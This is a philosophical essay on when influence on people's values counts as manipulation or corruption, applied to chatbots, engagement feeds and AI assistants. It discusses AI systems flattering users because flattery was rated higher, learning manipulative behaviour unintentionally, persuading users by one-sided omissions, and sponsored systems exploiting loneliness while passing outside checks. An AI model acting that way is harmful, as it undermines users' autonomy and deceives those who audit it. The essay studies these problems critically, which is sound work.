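Better records could show that a feed or a chatbot changed what someone values, but not that the change was wrongful. Friends, novels and grief also change people's values, and few people want protection from them. Part of the fear about AI is that its influence would be manipulative, and philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

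*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, addresses how to identify manipulation and why it is wrong when it is wrong. It opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do something she does not want to do. Short of force, he could charm her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the benefits, nag her or make her doubt her own judgment. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

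### Five accounts

One idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. A clear example would be a subliminal message that made people buy Coke without thinking, though real ones probably don't work like that. This definition excludes Irving's tactics, because Tonya still thinks about her choice whichever one he uses. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a case where another person sets off a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive an old relationship. This bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but it isn't manipulation. Some philosophers therefore say instead that manipulators subvert reason, by intentionally interfering with people's efforts to act on the reasons they have. That fits Irving's tactics better, but it leaves open which reasons count.

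*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily discover. For example, an advertiser might detect that a teenager feels like a failure and pick that moment to sell her something.

But people can also recognize manipulation and still be swayed by it. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, describes Zaire, a marketing expert who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why, tries to ignore them, and begins to doubt her decision anyway. Susser and colleagues suspect that cases of open manipulation are usually failed attempts to hide something, but the adverts affected Zaire even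 though she understood what the advertisers were doing. Klenk adds that if influence stopped being manipulation once the target noticed it, governments could too easily decide to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

A third account treats manipulation as trickery. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares the manipulator to someone adjusting three levers inside another person, for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulators try to move a lever away from what they themselves think is its ideal setting, just as liars say what they believe to be false. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to make Othello jealous of his faithful wife.

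Trickery does not explain peer pressure very well. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in to keep a cheap room in a hard-drinking fraternity house. Taylor's beliefs may all be true and his feelings appropriate, so he may not have been tricked. Noggle's more recent view is that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment. That fits a parent who gives in to nagging, but Taylor may have judged correctly that the room is worth the drinking.

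Other philosophers count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it without being convinced. Iago manipulates Othello without such pressure, so pressure cannot explain every case of manipulation, and most philosophers who discuss it do not claim that it does.

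Klenk's own account covers both trickery and pressure. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have to do so. A car salesman who asks a buyer to imagine what his colleagues would think of him in that car may use that line only because it sells cars. Klenk used to call this careless influence but now calls it indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care.

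This definition seems to count a candidate who dresses up for a job interview as manipulative, since the suit reveals little about what the candidate is like on an ordinary day. Klenk can accept that, because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and thinks it is wrong only where people ought to use persuasion instead. On his view, parents often manipulate small children without doing anything wrong. But then indifference alone cannot identify the wrongful influence that people fear from AI.

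### Three cases involving AI

Suppose a charity runs a chatbot to persuade people to give more weight to animal suffering. The chatbot says only true things, but it leaves out facts that would make people hesitate.

A feed tuned for engagement is not designed to promote a cause. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines Alice, who sees photos of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home, and clicks on an advert for concert tickets. An algorithm placed the advert after the photos because it had learned that people like her tend to click on such adverts after seeing such photos.

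An assistant can also shift values when nobody wants it to, as the neutral chatbots did for a few minutes in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. The table applies each account to these cases. It separates bypassing reason from subverting it because only subverting it requires an intention.

| Account | Intention required | One-sided chatbot | Engagement feed | Assistant with no aim of shifting values |
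|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | None | No, because users weigh the arguments | Yes, where it works without users' thinking | Only if the shift bypasses thought |
| Subverting reason | To interfere with someone's reasoning | Only if the charity means to interfere | Only if someone means to interfere | No |
| Trickery | To lead someone astray | Only if the charity thinks the missing facts matter | Only if someone means to lead users astray | No |
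| Hidden influence | To influence someone covertly | Yes, if the charity hides the omissions | Only if someone means to hide the influence | No |
| Pressure | To make refusal costly | No | Rarely | No |
| Indifference | To get a result by whatever works | Only if the charity ignores whether its arguments reveal reasons | Yes, for clicks and time spent | No |

The chatbot is the hardest case to judge. On Noggle's account, the charity is not manipulating anyone if it sincerely believes that the missing facts are irrelevant. Noggle accepts this kind of conclusion even about a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears, though he condemns the racist on other grounds. Klenk's account also seems not to count the charity as manipulative if it wants people to see what it regards as the real reasons for caring about animals.

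Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, disagrees. In his example, Anna is defending her pro-choice position on abortion to Bob, and she deliberately leaves out some true facts about fetal development that she thinks would mislead him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". Bob wants to decide using all the evidence he would consider relevant, but Anna has secretly decided for him what he can consider. Her method also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it would not work if Bob knew about it and had to agree to it.

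Breakey makes an exception when the listener has a compelling reason to expect omissions, as with a politician or a salesperson. He also excuses people who omit something only for lack of time, but a chatbot that can talk for hours will rarely have that excuse. The charity's chatbot would therefore be less likely to count as manipulative if it introduced itself as a campaigner than if it posed as a neutral adviser. Participants in the American election experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas the chatbot used by Teng and colleagues had hidden instructions. Breakey's account is the most convincing of these accounts, because people cannot allow for omissions they have no reason to suspect, however sincere the speaker is.

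### The missing intention

The feed raises a different problem because it may be impossible to find anyone who has the required intention. Graff considers the company, its staff and the algorithm. It is disputed whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its public statements are too carefully controlled to reveal much about any it has. Each employee may honestly deny having foreseen the result. The idea that an algorithm intends anything is highly controversial.

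Klenk's account requires less. The company wants Alice to keep looking and clicking, and it uses whatever methods achieve this, whether or not they show her any reason to do so. This counts as manipulation on Klenk's account, but only with respect to looking and clicking. A year of such evenings might also lead Alice to care more about being popular and less about her painting, but Klenk's definition does not cover that change because nobody was aiming at it.

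Graff discusses a proposal by Pepp and colleagues that doesn't require intention. It holds that behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in a certain way helps explain why it occurs. Suppose Alice's friend Brandon invites her to the concert while the photos are making her anxious. Her decision may be just as poor, but Brandon would have sent the same message anyway, whereas the feed shows her those photos because of their effect on people like her.

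This test also separates flattery from some other effects of chatbots. If a model learned to flatter because people rated flattering answers higher, then flattery's effect on people helps explain why the model flatters. The brief shift toward ambition that Rahman and colleagues measured probably did not shape training in this way, so it would not count as manipulation.

Graff objects that nobody may be able to explain why a complex algorithm produced a particular feed. He proposes instead that influence is wrong, at least to some extent, if it predictably endangers people's autonomy and whoever exerts it could refrain. Autonomy here means acting on reasons that fit one's wider commitments and plans. On this view, a company is responsible for foreseeable damage to autonomy even if it didn't intend any. However, *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that people can remain fully autonomous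 while someone manipulates them, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy rather than infer it from the manipulation.

Unintended influence is not rare in AI. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that systems may learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion without requiring intent, partly because of the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google had not wanted LaMDA to persuade him that it was.

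Much of the accidental corruption that Dai fears would therefore not be manipulation on most of these accounts. An assistant that honestly tries to help can lead its user toward worse values without tricking or pressuring anyone or hiding anything. Calling that corruption requires a standard for judging the values themselves as well as the methods used to change them.

### How values can be wrong about themselves

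One of Dai's readers doubted that such a standard exists, because a person's values already seem to be the standard. The reader added that people have no further reason for their most basic values, so all of these are arbitrary in one sense. The reader expected to feel indifferent in a completely alien situation, and thought that anyone who later talked them into a preference would mainly be changing their beliefs.

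The puzzle is less serious if a person judges by many values rather than a single standard, because they can then check one value against the others to see whether it has been distorted. Anti-realists can use this idea in several ways.

They can say that a value is corrupt if it came from a faulty process. One sign of such a process is that it could just as easily have produced the opposite value. The chatbot used by Teng and colleagues could argue for strictness or leniency, and moved people's ratings both ways. When a method works in either direction, the result may depend more on what the operator wanted than on what the person cares about. This sign is not conclusive, since a good lawyer can also find sound arguments on both sides, but it does not depend on which moral view is correct.

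Anti-realists can also check whether a new attitude conflicts with the person's other attitudes. Suppose a man's feed teaches him to despise the poor, although he still believes that nobody deserves blame for bad luck. His contempt is wrong by a standard he accepts. But a thorough manipulator would change his belief about luck as well, leaving no conflict. Philosophers of free will discuss an extreme version of this, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mind. Anti-realists could instead compare the new attitudes with the old ones, but almost any real change of values conflicts with something the person used to think.

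Or they can check whether the change in values depended on a false belief. Someone may come to put a chatbot's survival first because they believe that it suffers. If the new value would fade once they learned that it does not, they hold the value by mistake. Dai suggested that people's values apply to their mental picture of the world, not directly to the world, so a distorted picture can mislead them. Dai's example was ineffective charities, which may succeed by fooling the part of the mind that judges how much good a donation does. The donors have good values but misunderstand where their money goes. Checking for false beliefs does not help, however, when a persuader uses only true statements, as the animal charity does.

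A change in values that is rational, well informed and unwelcome is a hard case for all these answers. Suppose Ruth has always put her family first. She asks an assistant how much she owes to strangers, and it gives her accurate facts and the best arguments on each side. After a year of careful thought, she gives a stranger's child almost as much weight as her own grandchildren. Her earlier self would have been appalled, and even now she misses the closeness she used to feel.

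The process was sound, and Ruth believed nothing false. Her new value conflicts with her old devotion to her family but fits her equally old conviction that a child's worth does not depend on where it was born. Whether the change counts as corruption depends on which of those attitudes has priority, and the three answers don't settle that. Some philosophers would ask what Ruth would endorse after ideal reflection, but that is a separate test with its own problems.

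An anti-realist can reasonably say that Ruth's values are not corrupt and that a change can be painful without being a corruption. But this weakens the case for early commitment. By steps as sound as Ruth's, a whole society could reach values that people today would hate. Anyone who wants to prevent that by committing to values now has to argue that present values deserve protection simply because people hold them now, since there would be no fault in the process to object to.

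### When the manipulator is right

Realists think a person's values can be wrong in much the same way as a belief about the weather, so they can answer the puzzle directly by saying that corruption moves values away from the truth. On this view, whether Ruth's change was corruption or progress depends on whether people really ought to put their families first, and her regret does not settle that question.

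But a manipulator can also push people toward the truth. Suppose a platform secretly fills its feeds with invented stories about a persecuted minority, and this leads many users to stop hating that minority. A realist who thinks their hatred was wrong has to say their values improved. Yet the platform tricked them, and most people would call that manipulation. Noggle's sincere racist is the reverse case, since he moves people away from the truth but, on Noggle's account, does not manipulate them. A realist therefore needs one standard for judging people's values and another for judging how they came to hold them.

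The realist can still object to the platform's method. Its users have better values but no good grounds for them, like students who have copied the right answer. They may be unable to defend their new concern, and another set of invented stories could reverse it.

A good result may sometimes outweigh this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because Irving manipulates her. Many people would say that Irving did the right thing overall, but that it would have been better to help her honestly. His case differs from the platform's because he was protecting a decision Tonya had already made, whereas the platform's users had made no such decision.

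People who are sure they know the moral truth may see manipulation as a service to everyone else. Rival AI operators could each be sincere and confident while pushing people in different directions. Moral realism implies that at most one of two contradictory views is true, but the operators can't work out which from realism alone.

### Which accounts need moral truth

Identifying hidden influence or pressure does not require moral realism. Whether an advertiser hid a tactic or a doctor made refusal harder depends on what happened. The simple version of bypassing reason does not require realism either, because it concerns how a person's mind works. Calling any of these methods wrong is a moral judgment, but anti-realists make moral judgments too.

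Whether the trickery account of manipulation needs moral realism depends on who sets the ideals for people's attitudes. Noggle's version uses the influencer's own view of those ideals, so it works whether or not any moral view is true. But it also implies that sincere fanatics never count as manipulators when they say what they believe. Jason Hanna avoids this by requiring that the attitude the influencer encourages actually be faulty. If a dealer misleads a buyer about a car's mileage, the facts about the car are enough to show that the buyer's belief is faulty. But if a preacher teaches people to take pride in conquest and gets no facts wrong, their pride can be faulty only if there is some truth about what deserves pride. Klenk notes that the appeal of such objective norms depends on one's wider views about morality.

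Whether accounts on which manipulators subvert reason need moral realism also depends on which reasons they mean. An anti-realist can use these accounts if the reasons come from the target's own concerns, but the accounts need realism or something close to it if the reasons include moral ones that apply to people whatever they care about. Graff's idea of autonomy contains both possibilities, since anti-realists can easily accept that people's reasons should fit their own commitments but may disagree with realists about which reasons people have.

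The indifference account fits both realism and anti-realism more easily. Klenk's definition depends on whether the influencer cares about revealing any reasons that may exist, so one can apply it without knowing what they are. Breakey's rational manipulation also fits both views, because Anna wrongs Bob by hiding facts he would consider relevant, whether or not she is right about abortion. Realists and anti-realists could therefore agree to oppose hidden influence, deliberate trickery and one-sided advice presented as neutral without first agreeing on which values are correct. The only value they would need to fix is their shared objection to those methods.

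## Tests for telling endorsed change from corruption

Even if we agree that hidden influence and trickery are wrong, we still need a way to tell whether a particular change of values is a corruption. Ruth's change involved neither, and people can be tricked into values they would have been glad to reach honestly. Philosophers, legal scholars and AI researchers have proposed standards for judging the change itself, which mostly come down to five tests: whether the person approved of the change beforehand, approves of it afterwards, still approves after learning how it came about, would approve in some idealised state, or can still undo it.

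The tests can give different results for the same case. Suppose Owen eats meat every day and has never cared what happens to farm animals. He asks an AI system for recipes, and the conversation turns to where the meat comes from. After six weeks of these conversations, he gives up meat because he now cares about animal suffering for its own sake. His values have changed as well as his beliefs about farms.

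### Approval beforehand

The simplest rule counts a change as endorsed if the person wanted it before it started. This gives the right answer for a man who notices racist reactions in himself, wishes he did not have them, and asks for help losing them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls such a wish a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Many people seem to want such help. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) reports that 70% of about 200 people he asked online admitted to a self-control problem.

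Owen fails this test, because six weeks earlier he would have laughed at the idea. Many people whose values grew in ways they could not have foreseen also fail it. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All their friends have done it and love it, but say that no human can understand what it is like. The person can't compare the two lives in advance, and the friends' praise is poor evidence because it comes from people who now have the preferences of vampires.

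Paul thinks some real decisions are like this. Someone who has never tasted durian, a pungent fruit, cannot know whether they would prefer it to pineapple, but little depends on the answer. Having a first child is just as hard to imagine beforehand, and far more depends on it. If only informed approval counts, no first-time parent's change of values is endorsed, but if uninformed approval is enough, the change in someone who joins a cult out of curiosity is endorsed too.

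Paul advises people to decide by asking whether they want to discover who they will become. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of her book, Bykvist (2015) calls this answer surprising, since it seems possible to rationally refuse to become a vampire for other reasons. Even if the advice is good, it can't separate good changes from bad ones, because people can be as curious about joining a cult as about becoming parents.

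The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can work rationally toward values they do not yet have, a process she calls aspiration. The AI researcher Nora Ammann illustrates this with a man who dozes off at a jazz concert, suspects he is missing something, and listens attentively for weeks until he loves the music. He could not fully grasp the value of jazz when he started, but his inkling of its value gave him a reason to begin. A generous version of the test could treat that inkling as approval, but it would still exclude Owen, who only wanted recipes.

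The test is more useful when applied to the methods of change instead of the results. A person might accept being changed by facts, arguments and long acquaintance, but not by subliminal messages or addictive design. Franklin and colleagues call such wishes "preference-change preferences" and use them to separate permissible change from manipulation. They cite an argument that hidden influence leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want, whereas learning and deliberate work on one's own character do not. If Owen had always said that anyone was welcome to argue with him about anything, his change might pass the test.

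Asking whether people accept the methods used to change their values rules out little by itself, since people differ in what they accept. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), philosopher John Christman remarks that for any process that seems to undermine self-government, one can imagine someone who freely wants their choices formed that way.

### Approval afterwards

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend nudges, which steer people without removing any options, arguing that they make people better off "as judged by themselves". In one of Sunstein's examples, Jonathan enjoys talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. He is glad of the change, and can no longer imagine why anyone would do it. He did not want to change beforehand, but his approval afterwards seems to count for something. Most new parents pass by this standard, and so does Owen, who is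 pleased with his new life.

Sunstein also describes Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. But she would have liked an expensive plan with better cover just as much if her employer had enrolled her in that one, so her employer cannot use her approval to decide which plan to give her. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people may be happy whichever way they choose. They think that looking directly at people's welfare might settle such cases, though it may be hard to compare two very different lives.

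A manipulator can exploit this by installing the approval along with the value. Sunstein mentions the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero has come to love Big Brother. Installing the approval may take no extra work, since a person who has learned to love the leader will naturally be glad to have learned it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the extreme case of a person who is brainwashed into caring only about paperclips and then describes the brainwashing as seeing the light.

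A person's disapproval of a change in their values is stronger evidence that they were manipulated than their approval is that the change was sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of people whose values changed soundly approve afterwards, as do 70% of manipulated people. If the chance that a change was sound starts at 50%, approval raises it only to about 58%, while disapproval lowers it to about 14%. But if a manipulator were skilled enough to leave 95% of victims approving, neither answer would help tell sound change from manipulation.

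### Approval on learning the history

People can be content with a value because they don't know where it came from. In Christman's account, autonomy, or self-government, therefore depends partly on a person's history. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes the conditions from Christman's 1991 article. Under these conditions, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The lack of resistance must not be caused by anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

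Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes a version of the test from Christman's 2009 book that covers a person's basic values and commitments. Under this version, a competent person's value is their own if they would not feel alienated from it after thinking long and hard, in a variety of conditions and without distortion, about how they came to hold it. Being alienated from a value means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of one's life.

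Suppose Owen reads the full logs of his conversations. In one version, the system answered his questions fairly and told him about farms that treat animals well. In another, a maker of plant-based burgers paid for the conversations, and the system saved its worst slaughterhouse stories for evenings when he sounded lonely. Owen might keep his new concern for animals after reading the first log but, after reading the second, feel that it was never really his. Asking him whether he approved of the change would not have distinguished these cases, because he was equally content in both until he read the logs.

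Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admits that the early version can go wrong. A person might love playing the piano but hate how their crotchety teacher taught them. They would have resisted the lessons, yet the love of playing seems to be their own. The 2009 version probably handles this better, because a pianist can hate the lessons without feeling alienated from the piano. Christman also concedes that irrelevant accidents could affect what someone would have done in an imagined situation.

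Conditioning can also be so thorough that a person learns the whole history and still approves. Christman raised this objection to a similar account by the philosopher Robert Young. Christman's own account guards against it with the rule against distorting factors, but someone then has to say which factors distort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that an account that merely stipulates them does not explain why some influences threaten self-government and others do not. Asking the person to approve of their own approval doesn't help, because the manipulator may have shaped that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this as a threatened infinite regress, in which each approval needs another to validate it.

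Quante objects that "alienation" is ambiguous. If mild unease counts as alienation, hardly anyone's values pass, since most people have mixed feelings about parts of themselves. If only deep alienation counts, which Quante thinks is the fairest reading, the rule excludes few people except those who can no longer present a settled sense of who they are. Owen would then pass even if he felt rather used by the burger company, as long as it didn't bother him much and he carried on.

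### What an idealised person would accept

If actual people reflect badly, one could ask what they would accept with full information, enough time and no pressure. This test works well for values that rest on a false belief, as in Carlsmith's example of a man devoted to the happiness of a puppy that is really a robot with no feelings.

Carlsmith describes a less clear case, a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. It is uncertain whether an altruist's idealised self should read it. People who have read it would call the change an insight, while those who have not might call it brainwashing. Full information could also require a mind vastly larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of machines and light patterns that mean nothing to the original Carlsmith. The larger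 mind may have discovered something precious, or its values may simply have become foreign to his.

Different procedures can also lead the same person to different values. One idealised Owen might first visit a slaughterhouse, and another might first spend a year with a farming family that is fond of its herd. Each would eventually see everything the other had seen, but the early experiences could affect how they understood the later ones, and the two Owens might never agree about meat.

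Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure, and Carlsmith finds no neutral way to do it. Information alone does not determine the order of experiences or how much weight to give intuition against argument. If the choice rests on Owen's present attitudes, he may be torn between procedures, and he could never choose the wrong one. If it rests on his idealised attitudes, the reasoning is circular, like telling a group to choose its voting system by using the best one. Franklin and colleagues similarly observe that the usual conditions, such as calm reflection, are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life.

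One objection to idealisation is that people reflecting in a safe and familiar setting would have to judge situations they had never lived through. Christiano replied that anyone who thinks an experience would improve their views can let their idealised self have it, without the limits that technology and competition set in the real world. An idealised Owen could work on the farm and in the slaughterhouse before deciding anything. This answers the worry about ignorance well, but choosing experiences also takes judgment, as when the altruist has to decide whether to read the novel.

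Carlsmith leaves open that idealisation may still be useful, since many procedures might agree on some questions and people can decide how much authority to give the result. If nearly every idealised version of Owen objected to needless cruelty, Owen would have some reason to trust his new concern, even if those versions disagreed about eggs.

### Whether the change can be undone

Ammann looks at how a change happens rather than who approves of it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values are malleable and that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not. AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Holding people's values fixed to protect them from AI could therefore prevent legitimate changes as well as illegitimate ones.

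Ammann provisionally judges the legitimacy of a value change by how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. The man who taught himself to love jazz could have given up at any time. Ammann contrasts him with a woman whose cult used drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Both end up loving jazz, so any objection to the cult has to concern the process. A third person becomes obsessed with jazz as their recommendation feed fills up with jazz videos, and Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Owen's case is similar, since he never set out to reconsider meat but could have closed the app on any evening.

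A stricter test is whether the person can still go back once the change is complete. Some of the best changes in people's lives would fail this test, because most parents could not stop loving their children if they tried. According to the review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman thinks some commitments define people so completely that requiring the ability to reject them would be unrealistic.

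Even the milder requirement, that people can stop along the way, may exclude too much. One of Ammann's readers compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous, and argued that a person could reasonably accept such a change. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument, and granted that her standard would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. She was still inclined to keep the standard because she feared that giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

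The test can also be too lenient. Owen could eat a steak tonight, and only his new values stop him. If a manipulator had created those values, his freedom to go back to eating meat would do him little good. A more revealing check is whether he will still listen to a farmer who disagrees with him. One proposal in AI safety discussions is to distrust any set of values that forbids its holders to keep listening, though its proposer suspected it would miss subtler traps.

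### Judging from outside

Someone other than Owen may apply the tests. A worried sister, a researcher or a regulator might want to know whether an AI system has corrupted someone's values, and the system's operator might want to make sure they find nothing.

| Test | What an outsider would need | How a manipulator could pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | A record of what the person wanted before the influence began | Win vague consent early, then change the person in small steps |
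| Approval afterwards | Only the person's answer | Install approval together with the value |
| Approval on learning the history | Complete logs and the person's honest reaction to them | Supply a selective history, or condition the person to excuse it |
| Idealised approval | A chosen procedure and a guess at its result | Choose a procedure that leads to the desired answer |
| Ability to undo the change | Evidence that people can leave or change their minds, and sometimes do | Leave the exit open but remove the wish to use it |

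An outsider can apply Christman's test by imagining the person's reflection, as Quante notes, but the outsider's own values may affect what they imagine. Sharma and colleagues tried to limit such guesswork by giving detailed rules to the model that rated Claude conversations. Helping users articulate values they already held did not count as distortion, nor did a change that followed naturally from correcting a factual mistake. Regret about values counted only if the AI's influence in that conversation had caused it. These distinctions are sensible, but Owen would probably pass if he were content and seemed to have reached his own conclusions, even if the system had arranged his contentment.

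Approval beforehand looks harder to game, because nobody can change what Owen wanted before the conversations began, but a manipulator can still do it by dividing the change into steps. Owen might agree one evening to think about hens and, once he cares about hens, agree to think about pigs. Each evening's Owen approves the next step, but the Owen who asked for recipes would have rejected the final result. Good teachers also lead people step by step to views they would not have chosen at the start, so a gap between starting and final values is a reason to look closer, not proof of corruption.

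The standard of proof could depend on who is doing the influencing. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power an AI system has over people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility, ways to contest its influence, and independent measures of well-being. This seems right, because a more powerful system is better able to produce false approval. A company whose system talks to millions of people should probably have to keep logs of those conversations, though a friend who talks someone out of eating meat should not.

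Crude corruption, like the cult's, would fail several of these tests, but corruption by a manipulator who controlled what people wanted, what they heard and what records they saw might pass them all. The best protection would be evidence that predates the influence and that the manipulator cannot alter. Owen could write down today what he cares about and which kinds of persuasion he accepts, and leave a copy with his sister. He could still change his mind, and she could then compare his new values with what he wrote. Because corruption is hard to recognise, people have a good reason to record their values early, but they can do so without making those values permanent.

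## The objection that present values are already shaped

If Owen writes down his values today, other people will already have influenced what he lists. Perhaps when he was six he asked where ham came from and an uncle laughed at him, and since then he has seen thousands of adverts for meat but never a slaughterhouse. Anyone who fears that a chatbot could change Owen's values next year should also ask how the adverts have already shaped them.

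One objection to early commitment is that upbringing, propaganda, advertising and the pursuit of status produced the values people hold now, and that social media feeds and chatbots may have begun to influence them too. On this view, there is no set of values free of such influence to protect, and committing to today's values would also preserve the results of past manipulation.

The objection combines three claims that need separate answers. The historical claim is that nobody has ever had unshaped values. The comparative claim is that past influence was no better than the influence AI will bring. The practical claim is that nobody can say which date's values people should keep.

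### Looking for untouched values

The historical claim is plainly true. Even a commitment to careful inquiry can owe a lot to social rewards. *Wei Dai's Shortform* describes LessWrong as a place where members gain status by pointing out where others have not been sceptical enough, and says that they have "lucked into" the true form of moral progress.

One way to look for untouched values is to remove the results of every suspect influence and keep what is left. The social theorist Jon Elster tried something similar with desires. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster never defines an autonomous desire, and treats it as a "mere residual" left after he excludes the desires that irrational processes produced. Colburn objects that this does not explain what is wrong with those processes. People rarely choose to feel hungry or tired, for instance, but nobody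 thinks these desires are suspect. The method is even harder to apply to values, because removing everything that parents, friends and books contributed would leave almost nothing.

Biology might provide a starting point instead. A participant in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that human values have a well-understood source in evolution and that one description of them fits in a genome of about four gigabytes. This baseline predates advertising, but evolution did not select for goodness either, and it probably inclined people to favour their own group over outsiders. A genome also doesn't specify a position on slavery or free speech, so it leaves out much of what people would want to protect.

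A common reply is that present values need not be pure to be worth protecting, only better than what would replace them. If a factory has polluted a lake for decades, people still have good reason to keep a second factory away. This answers the historical claim, but people with different values will disagree about which changes make values worse, whereas chemists can measure whether water is getting worse. Fixing values would also preserve the effects of earlier influences, just as freezing the lake would trap the first factory's waste. The reply therefore supports restricting new manipulation much better than it supports fixing values.

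### Values formed under bad conditions

A commitment to present values could preserve adaptive preferences by mistake. These are preferences that people form by adjusting to the options they have. *Sour Grapes* by Elster illustrates them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, the fox does not choose this change, which happens through a drive he is unaware of. Elster argues that if preferences could adapt without limit, people would be satisfied whatever a government did, so a government that wanted to give people what they want could not use their satisfaction to choose its policies. The same would be true of an AI system that could reshape its users' wishes.

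In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they knew no other way of life and did not think their conditions were unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to question those conditions, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked about the biggest change, they answered "We are cleaner now", and they would not have chosen to go back. If the women had committed to their values before the programme, that commitment would have protected their acceptance of dirty water.

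People's own reports can hide this kind of harm. Nussbaum cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. The economist Amartya Sen has often discussed it. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to have worse health and nutrition.

But adaptation can also be healthy. Nussbaum once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and many children want to fly like birds. Giving up these wishes resembles what the fox did, but most people are better off for it. Nussbaum argues that distinguishing such cases from the acceptance of dirty water requires a view of what people are entitled to, as well as an account of how the preference arose.

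Colburn thinks the process can explain more than that. He argues that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they depend on covert influence, so the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. Someone who knowingly adjusts their ambitions to fit their options is planning their character, which can even increase their autonomy. This would distinguish a singer who deliberately turns to teaching from the fox. But it would not explain what is wrong when a woman knowingly resigns herself to dirty water. Nussbaum's approach works better for that case.

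People's choices are also easily mistaken for their values. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Serene Khader, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it arose in conditions that do not support flourishing, and the person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader denies that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy, because many of them choose reasonably among bad options. In one of her examples, a woman risks HIV infection to avoid angering the husband she depends on for income and safety. Her choice does not show that she cares little about her health. If an AI system inferred people's values from their behaviour and then locked them in, it could make choices like hers permanent even though her values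 were not the problem.

### Does an accidental origin matter?

If so many values result from circumstances, perhaps people should stop trying to preserve them. Gordon Seidoh Worley came close to this view in "Let Values Drift" (listed under June 2019 in LessWrong's *Value Drift*). Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, worry that they will become less altruistic with age. Worley replied that conditions in their lives had led them to value altruism, and that they should accept it if new conditions led them to value something else. Most people would be troubled to find racists arranging incentives to keep one another racist despite contrary evidence, and Worley thought they should be equally troubled when altruists do the same to keep one another altruistic.

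A critic answered that the argument would apply to every value, since all values have causes that could have been different, so it cannot help people decide which ones to keep. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a value is not worth preserving if it could have turned out otherwise. That premise is itself a value judgment, and the critic rejected it. The critic was no more troubled by having acquired their values by luck than the winner of a race is by the thought that someone else might have won. Worley denied making any claim about what people should do, but still thought that people resist drift because they are attached to their present values and fear change.

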